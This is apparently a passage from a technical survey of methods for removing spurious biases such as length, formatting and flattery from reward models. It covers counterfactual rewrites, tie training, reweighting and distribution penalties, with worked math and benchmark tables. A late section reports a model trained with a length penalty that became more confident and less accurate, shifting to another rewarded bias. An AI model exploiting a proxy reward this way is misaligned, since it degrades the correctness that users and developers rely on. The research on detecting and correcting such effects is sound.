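They first replaced the oracle's attributes with five fixed ones that are commonly spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. They kept the rest of the pipeline the same, and accuracy on RewardBench fell significantly. So neither Gemini's prose nor a large number of rewritten pairs is enough to explain the gain. But this control trains the reward model to prefer answers for bad reasons, so we would expect it to do poorly whether or not isolating attributes matters. A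 more informative control would be to have the same oracle make each answer better or worse overall, without naming an attribute. If that worked equally well, changing one quality at a time would be unnecessary. The global-warming example gives some reason to suspect that it is, because three of its five upgrades make much the same change.

With a weaker oracle, the open model Gemma-3-27B-it, Crome scored 85.15% on RewardBench and 67.90% on reWordBench, compared with 82.53% and 64.68% for RRM. So the method doesn't depend on Gemini. But its lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.4 to 3.2 on reWordBench, and on Chat Hard it dropped below RRM. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the causal framework. But the framework was the same with both oracles, so the smaller leads are better evidence that the oracle matters a great deal. Gemma-3-27B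 is also three times the size of Gemma-2-9B, the model it helps to train. Using Gemma-2-9B as its own oracle would show how much the framework achieves without outside knowledge.

The budget-matched runs test whether Crome does better only because it costs more. RRM received 25% or 50% more examples to offset the cost of Crome's rewrites, and it averaged between 82.5% and 82.8% on RewardBench. Crome scored 87.9% with the standard amount of data. With a fifth or a third less data, it scored about 86% on RewardBench, and its reWordBench score did not fall. More examples of RRM's kind would not close the gap. However, these runs equalise money and data but not information, because RRM's extra examples contain nothing from Gemini. A fairer comparison would spend the same $120 on having Gemini relabel the original pairs, then train an ordinary reward model on those labels.

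Srivastava and colleagues also had each oracle judge RewardBench directly. Gemini scored 84.96%, and the reward model trained on its rewrites scored 87.90%. For Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 82.96% and 85.20%. A reward model that only copied its oracle's judgments should not outscore the oracle, so Crome does more than imitate it. The result doesn't show that the oracle's knowledge was unimportant, because the reward model also learned from 60,000 preference pairs that the oracle did not train on in this experiment. Even the ordinary reward model beats Gemini on Chat. The oracles also judged without a list of attributes. Writing a false sentence on request is easier than spotting one in someone else's answer, so a model's rewrites may teach a distinction that the model often misses when judging. Srivastava and colleagues give a similar explanation, which they call a knowledge–computation gap.

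The Safety results fit the knowledge explanation best. Crome raised pairwise accuracy in that category from 77% to 87%, and Gemini's own accuracy is 86%. The appendix titles its prompt for worsening answers "Non-Safety", which suggests that harmful requests had a separate prompt, but the appendix doesn't include one. Srivastava and colleagues report that upgraded answers to harmful requests are refusals more often than the original chosen answers are, 21.3% against 17.2%. The standard deviations are 13.3 and 9.5 points, so this difference is not evidence of anything by itself.

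Better preference data can supply the same knowledge without any rewriting. An ordinary reward model trained on 20,000 examples from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, scored 88.65% on Safety, higher than Crome's score with UltraFeedback. When Srivastava and colleagues applied both augmentation methods to the Skywork examples, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2 on Safety, but it still led by 3.3 points on Reasoning and 1.9 on reWordBench. Most of the safety gain on UltraFeedback therefore seems to come from making up for that dataset's shortage of good refusals. The smaller gains on Skywork are better evidence for the method, though Gemini wrote the rewrites there too.

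## Pairs labelled as ties

Crome relies on ties to reduce bonuses for features that its rewrites leave alone, such as bold text, and RRM adds ties too. For a tie with margin $m$ and a target probability of one half, the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right).$$

The loss on a tie is lowest at $m = 0$, where it equals $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, and rises equally on both sides, whereas the loss on an ordinary pair keeps falling as the margin grows. At $m = 2$ the tie loss is 1.127 and its gradient is 0.381, so a training step reduces the margin. The gradient is about $m/4$ for small margins and never exceeds 0.5.

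Liu and colleagues set the target probability for ties to 0.5. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, instead pick the winner of each tie at random and leave the usual loss unchanged. At a margin of 2, a random label that agrees with the model's ranking pushes the margin up with a gradient of 0.119, and one that disagrees pushes it down with a gradient of 0.881. The average is 0.381 downwards, the same as with the 0.5 target. The 0.5 target seems safer if training passes over the data several times, because a large network could memorise the random winners.

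A developer could also add pairs in which the plainer response is better and wins. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language post about the work, compares this approach with ties. If the model scores the loser 2 higher than the winner, such a pair gives a gradient of 0.881, more than twice that of a tie. But when the margin reaches zero, the pair's gradient is still 0.5 while a tie's is zero, so too many of these pairs would train the model to penalize bold text.

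### Four ways to build a tie

The effect of a tie label depends on what the two responses have in common. The table compares the ties used in RRM with three kinds that Srivastava and colleagues tried for Crome.

| Construction | What stays the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RRM's off-topic responses | Neither response answers the prompt | The model may become indifferent only when responses are off topic |
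| Irrelevant-query neutrals | Neither response answers the prompt, but both answer the same original question | As above |
| Causally aligned neutrals | The prompt and the content | The rewrite may miss a difference in quality, or remove the difference in style |
| Paraphrase neutrals | The prompt and the content of one answer | Length and format may hardly change |

Four of RRM's six ties per example combine responses from two different prompts, so a sonnet may be paired with a Python script. The two responses in Crome's irrelevant-query neutrals are more similar to each other. In one example, both summarise the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher, and one ends with an extra sentence about the play's central conflict. Crome pairs them with an unrelated question about whether a programmer needs different code for two serial-port standards. Neither summary answers it, so they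 are labelled a tie.

Keeping the two texts together helps discourage the model from rewarding side effects of rewriting. Suppose making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The longer version wins under its own prompt, but the same two texts tie under the question about serial ports. A length bonus that ignores the prompt raises the margin in both cases, so training on the tie penalizes it. A reward for clearly answering the question in the prompt fits both labels. The two RRM ties that keep another example's chosen and rejected responses together work the same way.

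To make a causally aligned neutral, the oracle keeps the original prompt and rewrites the worse answer until its content matches the better one's, ideally without changing its style. The two answers then tie. This comes closest to the comparison a developer cares about, between two relevant answers of equal quality in different styles, but it is also the hardest neutral for the oracle to write. If the rewrite leaves out an important fact, the tie label trains the reward model to treat that fact as worthless. Paraphrase neutrals are less risky because the oracle only has to reword one answer, but they can only make the model indifferent to features that a paraphrase changes.

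### From off-topic to on-topic answers

The two off-topic constructions share a weakness. A reward model can give a bonus for a spurious feature to on-topic responses alone, as in the bold-text example for RRM. Every off-topic tie then has a margin of zero and produces no gradient, so the bias remains in full for on-topic responses.

Mao and colleagues found that a reward model's margins between responses tend to persist when the prompt is changed at random. An ordinary reward model therefore probably starts out applying most of its bonus for bold text to off-topic responses too. Off-topic ties would correct that bias at first, but training could then rebuild it for relevant answers alone.

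The ablation of RRM gives little evidence that its ties matter. Liu and colleagues trained language models with DPO on the preferences of two reward models, one trained with ties and one without. They tested the resulting language models on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions on which a language model scores the answers out of ten.

| Measure | RRM | RRM without ties |
|---|---|---|
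| MT-Bench, first turn | 8.70 | 8.65 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.87 | 8.21 |
| MT-Bench, overall | 8.31 | 8.44 |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 52.49 | 51.73 |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,723 | 1,722 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that dropping the ties slightly hurts quality, but the overall MT-Bench score is higher without them. Differences this small could easily be noise. The response lengths are more informative. Responses were 2,416 characters long with the ordinary reward model, and RRM shortened them by the same amount with or without ties, so the reduction must come from the pairs of one on-topic and one off-topic response.

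Crome's ablation compares types of neutral pair. Irrelevant-query neutrals, which Srivastava and colleagues use in the main method, did best on RewardBench, while causally aligned neutrals did best on reWordBench. The reWordBench result is what one would expect if learning to ignore differences between off-topic answers transfers imperfectly to on-topic answers. reWordBench edits relevant answers in ways that should not matter, and only the aligned neutrals include similar cases.

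### Two sources of spurious weight

Moya and colleagues explain mathematically why ties should work. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. Core features determine how good a response really is, and spurious ones do not. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, with mean $\mu$ and second-moment matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$. Their analysis concerns DPO, but with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model it describes ordinary reward-model training. If margins are small, the weights that minimise the loss are $\theta = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight is

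$$\theta_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

Two quantities in the numerator can make this weight non-zero. The mean $\mu_s$ is positive if chosen responses are longer on average. The cross term $\Sigma_{cs}$ is positive if the more accurate response in a pair tends to be longer. Moya and colleagues call the effect of this cross term correlation leakage. Neither quantity shrinks with more data from the same source. By their Theorem 4.1, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero whenever either quantity is.

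The two terms in the numerator can cancel. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and none on length. Suppose also that the differences in accuracy and length each have a second moment of 1, and that their cross moment is 0.5. Then $\mu_c \approx 0.2$, $\mu_s \approx 0.1$ and the numerator is $0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0$. More generally, if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model on core features that the reward model can compute, fitting it to unlimited data recovers the raters' weights, including the zero weight on length, unless the features are perfectly correlated. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* therefore goes too far when it claims in its comments that spurious weight appears even when the preference data perfectly match the responses' real quality.

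The weight can still arise in at least three ways. Raters may like length for its own sake. The model may measure accuracy only roughly, so that length adds information about accuracy. Training may also stop early, while the weight is still positive from the first updates, which follow $\mu$, because $\mu_s$ is positive. The last two seem likely for language models, which can judge length far more easily than they can check facts and often train on preference data for a single pass.

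Ties have neither source of spurious weight. Their core features are equal, so spurious features can't correlate with a difference in quality, and the random labels make the mean difference zero. Ties only increase $\Sigma_{ss}$, which increases the loss from any spurious weight. For example, suppose raters put a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.2 on length, with the same second moments as before. Ordinary training recovers both weights. If ties make up 30% of the data and their lengths vary as much as those of ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls to 0.13. If the second moment of length in the ties is five times as large, it falls to 0.05. Ties therefore work best when the two responses are equal in quality but very different in style.

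The weight on accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.47 in the second case because accuracy absorbs some of the effect of length. That wouldn't change the ranking here, but with several core features it could favour those that correlate with length, such as detail, over the others. Similarly, with several spurious features, ties that vary only in length can increase the weight on bullet points if longer responses also contain more of them. The main theorem on ties excludes harmful cases of this kind with an extra condition, which Moya and colleagues put in an appendix.

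Tied responses need not be exactly equal in quality. In simulations, the spurious weight still fell sharply when tied responses differed a little in their core features. A systematic error in judging equality is more dangerous. Suppose raters judge responses by $\Delta R + b\,\Delta Z$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in quality and $\Delta Z$ the difference in length. They will call two responses equal when $\Delta R = -b\,\Delta Z$, so that extra length makes up for lower quality. The model's margin on such a pair is $(\theta_s - b\,\theta_c)\,\Delta Z$, which is zero when $\theta_s = b\,\theta_c$. Training on these ties would therefore preserve the raters' bias exactly.

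This matters because the post suggests collecting ties by having human or AI annotators mark two responses as about equally good, and by using the pairs that some companies now discard. Its reply to a commenter acknowledges that the judge's own errors limit this approach. Ties from a careful judge can remove the influence of features that sway hurried raters, but not of features that also fool the careful judge.

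### Hotels with nicer lobbies

Moya and colleagues first tested neural networks on artificial data in which the spurious features helped to predict the winner. When they reversed that relationship in the test data, a network trained on ordinary pairs was right about 25% of the time, with either 2,000 or 128,000 training pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy reached about 70%, but ties helped only in larger training sets.

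They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with DPO to choose between two described hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Seven other details, including the building's age and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. The ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality and made up 30% of the training set. Informative ties gave one hotel the best values of all seven details and the other the worst. In uninformative ties, the details followed the small remaining difference in quality. The table shows percentage accuracy on test sets that kept, removed or reversed the correlation.

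| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| With uninformative ties | 91.20 | 81.85 | 76.90 |
| With informative ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

The extra training data can't explain the whole gain, because both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs. In a separate series of runs, making ties just 10% of the training set raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points. But the best model still relied on the seven details. Its score fell by almost ten points when the details became random, while a model that ignored them would score about the same on all three tests.

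### Choosing ties by their margin

If ties differ in how much they help, a developer could train on only the most useful ones. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out how much a single tie contributes. They measure reliance by the spurious energy $E = \mathbb{E}[(\theta_s^\top \Delta\phi_s)^2]$, which is the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the margin on ordinary pairs. Starting from a model trained on $N$ ordinary pairs, adding tie $j$ reduces $E$ by approximately

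$$A_j = \frac{1}{2N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle,$$

again with $\beta = 1$. Here $m_j$ is the model's margin on the tie and $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features between its two responses. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the spurious weights once the core weights have adjusted.

The first factor measures how strongly training on the tie changes the model. If two responses differ by 300 words but the model already gives them the same reward, then $m_j = 0$, the gradient is zero and training on the tie changes nothing. The second factor measures whether the change reduces reliance on spurious features overall. It can have the wrong sign, for instance when correcting one spurious feature increases the weight on another. In simulations with a linear model, the formula correctly predicted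 whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases.

Computing $A_j$ requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of the spurious features, while computing the margin $m_j$ requires only the model's scores for the two responses. If the ties' spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in ordinary pairs, the expected value of $A_j$ is proportional to $m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$. The expected value for a tie with a margin of 2 is then about twelve times that for a tie with a margin of 0.5, and the best rule that uses margins alone is to pick the ties on which the model is most confident that one response is better. The filter in RRM and Crome is a cruder version of this rule, since it keeps every tie whose margin is at least 0.85 in either direction.

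Moya and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks. The first was a new version of the hotel task, in which they made each tie by copying the seven irrelevant details from another hotel into the better hotel's profile. The second used pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, where the safe one always won and usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. Each tie paired the safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. They scored 2,000 ties with a model trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs, then trained a new model from scratch on those pairs and the selected ties. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pairs that reversed the correlation.

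| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2 | 62.6 | about 82 |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4 | 71.1 | about 80 |

Selection helped in every case, but using all the ties helped more, so the rule mainly saves computation. For Llama, an estimate of the full formula did about as well as the margin on hotels but worse on emojis, so the extra computation is hard to justify. The Qwen results come from a single run, and accuracy on hotels fell from 55.7% to 46.0% when the number of selected ties rose from 300 to 400.

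A model can also do well on a reversed test by learning the opposite bias. Moya and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the irrelevant details carried no information. With 500 ties, selection raised Llama's accuracy on this test from 85.7% to 92.9% for hotels and from 77.5% to 81.3% for emojis, so it did more than reverse the bias. Removing the bias also lowered accuracy on ordinary emoji test pairs, from 96.1% to 92.6% when the model was trained on all the ties.

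Training a finished model further with ties worked less well than training a fresh model with them. When the researchers continued training the scored Llama model with all 2,000 hotel ties, its accuracy on the reversed test reached 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for the fresh model. The continued model's average squared margin between hotels that differed only in irrelevant details rose from 27.4 to 32.8, while the fresh model's was 0.48. A developer who checked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the continued model had become less sensitive to those details.

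The rule is riskier when people or language models judge which pairs are ties. A program built the ties in these experiments, so the two responses had the same core content. In natural data, a large margin may reflect a real difference in quality that the judge missed. Picking the largest margins would then favour the mislabelled pairs. The same problem affects RRM's ties, whose responses usually differ in content, and Moya and colleagues say their theory does not cover those ties. Someone would need to recheck the selected pairs before training on them, though a small selection makes that practical.

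## Rewriting a known surface feature while keeping the content

A developer who suspects that a reward model relies on a particular feature, such as length, can rewrite a response to change that feature but keep the content. Crome instead names the wanted qualities and doesn't list the spurious features. Naming the spurious feature makes the intervention easier to check, but it doesn't address features that nobody suspected. The rewritten responses can be used as training data, or only to measure how strongly a reward model reacts to the feature.

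### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, have GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant to separate the effect of length from that of content. Suppose a longer response A competes with a shorter response B:

- The *content-fixed* variant A′ keeps the meaning of A but has the length of B. GPT-4o-mini adds or removes filler and repetition, paraphrases, or changes the format.
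- The *length-fixed* variant A″ keeps the length of A but changes its content, for instance by dropping details or swapping facts. In one example, a singer's fourth album becomes the fifth.

Two responses count as "the same length" if they fall into the same one of five bins. The second-longest bin runs from 204 to 377 tokens, so one response can be almost twice as long as the other.

Kim and colleagues sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer, discarded the labels and scored the responses with a reference reward model. The preference flips if the model ranks A above B but ranks B above A′, a variant of A with the same content. For example, A might score 2.0, B 1.5 and A′ 1.1. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its content-fixed variants caused a flip, which happened in 47% of pairs. Each of these pairs provides training examples in which B is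 preferred to A′ and A is preferred to A″.

Both kinds of training example compare responses of about the same length. They train the reward model to judge content when the lengths are similar, but they leave any bonus for length mostly unchanged, just as Crome's rewrites do for features they don't alter. The pair A and A′ is the one that isolates length, but the method uses it only for diagnosis. Labelling that pair a tie, as Crome does with its paraphrase neutrals, would penalise the bonus directly.

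The labels may also be wrong. B is labeled better than A′ because the reference model already ranks them that way, not because a person compared them. Kim and colleagues justify this by assuming that any preference between responses of equal length reflects content. But the reference model is OpenLLaMA-3B, a name they also use for an unaligned base language model. If it had no preference training, its flips would be weak evidence of quality. The labels on A″ are doubtful for a different reason, which is that one of the editing instructions in Kim and colleagues' 2025 preprint asks for relevant examples, and these could make A″ better than A.

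They tested the method on an existing reward model built from OpenLLaMA-3B. One version updated all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows percentage accuracy. The last column covers Chatbot Arena pairs in which the preferred answer was at least two bins shorter. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote between two answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench average | RewardBench Chat | RewardBench 2 Factuality | Shorter answer preferred |
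|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6 | 71.8 | 36.4 | 24.9 |
| All weights updated | 50.6 | 49.1 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| LoRA | 49.7 | 73.2 | 36.1 | 24.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The fully trained model no longer favours the longer answer, but it also lost the ability to rank chat responses, the only RewardBench category where the original model did better than guessing. That loss counts against Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the method reduces length bias without compromising general performance. The LoRA version could still rank chat responses, but it also still favoured longer answers. The gain in factuality is more encouraging, and it makes sense for a model trained on answers with altered facts.

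The language models trained with these rewards improved more than one would expect from the benchmark scores. After PPO, their length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 36–37%, compared with 19% when training used the original reward model, and their responses were about half as long. Against the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate rose from 7% to about 12.5%.

### Using rewrites only as probes

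Training on rewrites requires a label for each new pair. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using edited responses only to decide how much weight to give each original pair.

Their edits follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. A program removes headings, bullet points and repeated sentences, or replaces flattering phrases with neutral ones. It shortens the chosen response only if that response is much longer than the rejected one. Edits to mathematical responses must preserve every number, and at least 85% of the tokens must overlap with the original. The minimum overlap is 75% for code and 55% for other text.

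Let $m_i$ be the margin on pair $i$, and $m_{i,k}$ the margin after edit $k$ to the chosen response. With $K_i$ valid edits, the sensitivity and weight of the pair are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\Big(|m_i - m_{i,k}| + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[m_{i,k}<0]\Big), \qquad w_i = \max(w_{\min},\, 1-\gamma s_i).$$

The first term measures how far the edits move the margin, and the second adds a penalty $\mu$ whenever the rejected response scores higher. Training minimises the average of $-w_i \log\sigma(m_i)$, with $\gamma = 1$ and $w_{\min} = 0.1$. For example, if a margin of 0.8 falls to 0.6 after removing bullet points and to 0.3 after shortening, the sensitivity is 0.35 and the weight is 0.65. A pair with no valid edits keeps its full weight.

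The penalty term applies whenever the edited margin is negative, even if the original margin was negative too. It therefore reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly for reasons unrelated to style, even though such pairs may be the most useful for training.

DynaCF recomputes the weights at every step after a short warm-up. Computing them only once can correct the length bias too little or too much. Suppose again that the longer response wins 80% of pairs and the model can only learn a bonus $b$ for length, whose best value without weighting is 1.39. Shortening the chosen response to match the rejected one moves the margin by $b$, so pairs won by the longer response have weight $1-b$, while the others keep weight 1. With recomputed weights, the bonus settles where $b = \log\frac{0.8(1-b)}{0.2}$, which is about 0.56. If a developer computed the weights only once, before the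 model learned the bonus, they would all be 1 and the bonus would still reach 1.39. Computing them once at $b = 1.39$ would give pairs won by the longer response the minimum weight of 0.1 and push the bonus to −0.92, a strong preference for short responses.

Fixed weights also worked badly in the experiments. On RM-Bench, which compares correct and subtly wrong responses in different styles, Qwen3-4B scored 69.0% with ordinary training, 66.4% with weights computed before training, 67.7% with weights computed once after the warm-up, and 73.1% with continually updated weights. RM-Bench pairs are hard when the wrong response has the more elaborate style and easy when the correct one does.

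| Percentage accuracy | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The gap between easy and hard pairs is a rough measure of reliance on style. DynaCF reduces it from 50 points to 41 for the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36 for the larger one, so most of the gap remains. One would expect this from a method that reduces the influence of a shortcut but adds no examples that counter it.

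Liu, Miao and colleagues also tried adding the edited pairs to the training loss, with the edited chosen response still preferred to the rejected one. The average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%, depending on the coefficient of the extra loss. Ordinary training scored 71.9%, so the edited pairs seem redundant once the weights are in place, rather than harmful in themselves.

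### What else a rewrite changes

DynaCF's rules are predictable but can make only simple edits. A language model can rewrite an answer more thoroughly, but when asked to change the length it may also fix typos, change the tone or add detail. The difference in reward between the original and the rewrite then includes the effect of all these changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length, they have GPT-4o shorten a long answer and then lengthen the result. For a short answer, GPT-4o lengthens first and then shortens. They compare the rewards of the two rewrites and ignore the original's. Because GPT-4o produced both rewrites, its habitual corrections should affect both.

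To derive the estimator, let $W$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Let $Z$ stand for everything a rewrite leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it may disturb, such as spelling. RATE makes two assumptions:

1. After a rewrite, $\xi$ has the same distribution whether the rewrite made the answer longer or shorter.
2. The reward is a sum $g(W,Z) + h(\xi)$ for each prompt, so the side effects are worth the same in long and short answers.

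For a long original with side properties $\xi_0$, comparing the original with a single rewrite gives an expected difference of

$$g(1,Z) - g(0,Z) + h(\xi_0) - \mathbb{E}[h(\xi)].$$

The last two terms are the error from rewriting. In the comparison between the two rewrites, $\mathbb{E}[h(\xi)]$ cancels, which leaves $g(1,Z) - g(0,Z)$, the effect of length. RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

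Two of the answers in Reber and colleagues' paper show how much the correction can matter. The rewards come from ArmoRM, an open reward model, and each estimate is the longer text's reward minus the shorter text's.

| Original answer | Original reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, about shooter games | 0.117 | 0.155 (longer) | 0.147 (shorter) | 0.038 | 0.007 |
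| Long, about the website Digg | 0.137 | 0.113 (shorter) | 0.110 (longer) | 0.024 | −0.003 |

The average is 0.031 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. The first original was in careless lower-case prose, and it kept most of its gain when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain came from the better prose. The second answer lost reward when GPT-4o shortened it and didn't regain it when GPT-4o lengthened it, perhaps because the first rewrite removed details the second could not restore.

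Reber and colleagues also tested RATE on an effect that should be close to zero, that of beginning a film review with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked when rewriting the reviews. One review scored −7.6 in its original form and −5.6 after each rewrite, so the single-rewrite estimate is that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE's estimate is zero. As the number of typos increased, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, but RATE's stayed close to it.

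The first assumption is less likely to hold for length than for initial letters. Lengthening tends to add detail and shortening tends to remove it, so this side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite and doesn't cancel out. RATE would include the added detail in its estimate of the effect of length. Reber and colleagues accept that the instruction to the rewriter partly defines the attribute, and they recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction.

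On real reward models, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the difference in average reward between long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages in this way. This is a reason for caution about the correlations between reward and length that Singhal and colleagues reported, although they also found that optimising the reward made responses longer.

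RATE measures an effect but doesn't train the reward model, so a developer still needs another method to remove the bias. RATE can then help check whether that method worked. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), for example, tests its reward models by comparing their scores for different rewrites of the same answer, including longer ones.

### Several named biases

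Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrites to test four reward models for five biases: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each bias, they compared the models' preferences with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs. The models preferred the longer version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. Since both versions were rewrites, this is better evidence of length bias than a correlation.

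A preference that people share is not a bias by this standard. For example, the reward models preferred answers with lists about 90% of the time, and people preferred them about as often. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. This label is less likely to be wrong than those of Kim and colleagues, because people had already preferred the chosen response and adding jargon or vagueness to the other one is unlikely to reverse that. They then fine-tuned the existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per bias. For the structure and jargon biases, they also included some ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage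 points.

| Feature | Preference for the version with the feature | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improves only for vagueness and jargon. The slight increases in disagreement for structure and sycophancy may be noise, but Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely, because the response with the added feature is rejected in every new pair. The rejected response is also always GPT-4o's text, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's style. Crome reduces this risk by balancing upgrades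 and degradations.

Training against length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The preference for longer answers fell from 60% to 45%, and the preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 21%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid having to choose the biases beforehand by training a language model to read two scored responses and propose specific behaviours that might explain the difference in reward. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers its reward. Requiring both helps with imperfect rewrites, since general polishing would tend to raise the reward in both cases and so fail the second test. Even after training on this feedback, the best explainer's proposals passed both tests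 only 48% of the time. He, Wu and colleagues then select the behaviours that seem unrelated to quality and add them to rejected responses, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues do. A person or model still has to judge which behaviours should affect the reward, but does so after the explainer has proposed them.

### When another bias takes over

Removing the reward for one feature can lead a language model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

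This experiment changed the reward directly instead of retraining the reward model on rewrites, so it doesn't show that the methods of Kim and colleagues or DynaCF have the same side effect. They could still have it, because if a reward model gives too much reward for both length and confidence, correcting only for length leaves confidence as a way to earn reward.

Ordinary tests would probably not show whether a correction has removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that all three outcomes can give the same scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each one. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases and found none with enough reported evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They propose optimising responses against the corrected reward, starting from at least two language models, and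 measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

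## Penalising differences in reward between groups of responses

Rewriting responses and labelling ties both change the reward model's training pairs. A developer can instead keep the pairs and add a penalty to the loss when long or flattering answers systematically earn different rewards from the rest. Wang and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Chicago, call a reward model trained this way a causal reward model. Their method needs no rewrites or new labels, only a record of the unwanted feature for each response. It enforces independence conditions derived by Veitch and colleagues. An invariant reward must satisfy these conditions under the right causal graph, but satisfying them does not guarantee that a reward is invariant.

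### A distance between two sets of rewards

The penalty has to be zero when two groups of responses have the same distribution of rewards, and positive otherwise. Comparing averages isn't enough, because a group whose rewards are all 1 has the same average as a group split evenly between 0 and 2. Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. It is the largest difference in average that any function in a class $\mathcal{F}$ can produce between distributions $P$ and $Q$:

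$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim Q}[f(b)]\big).$$

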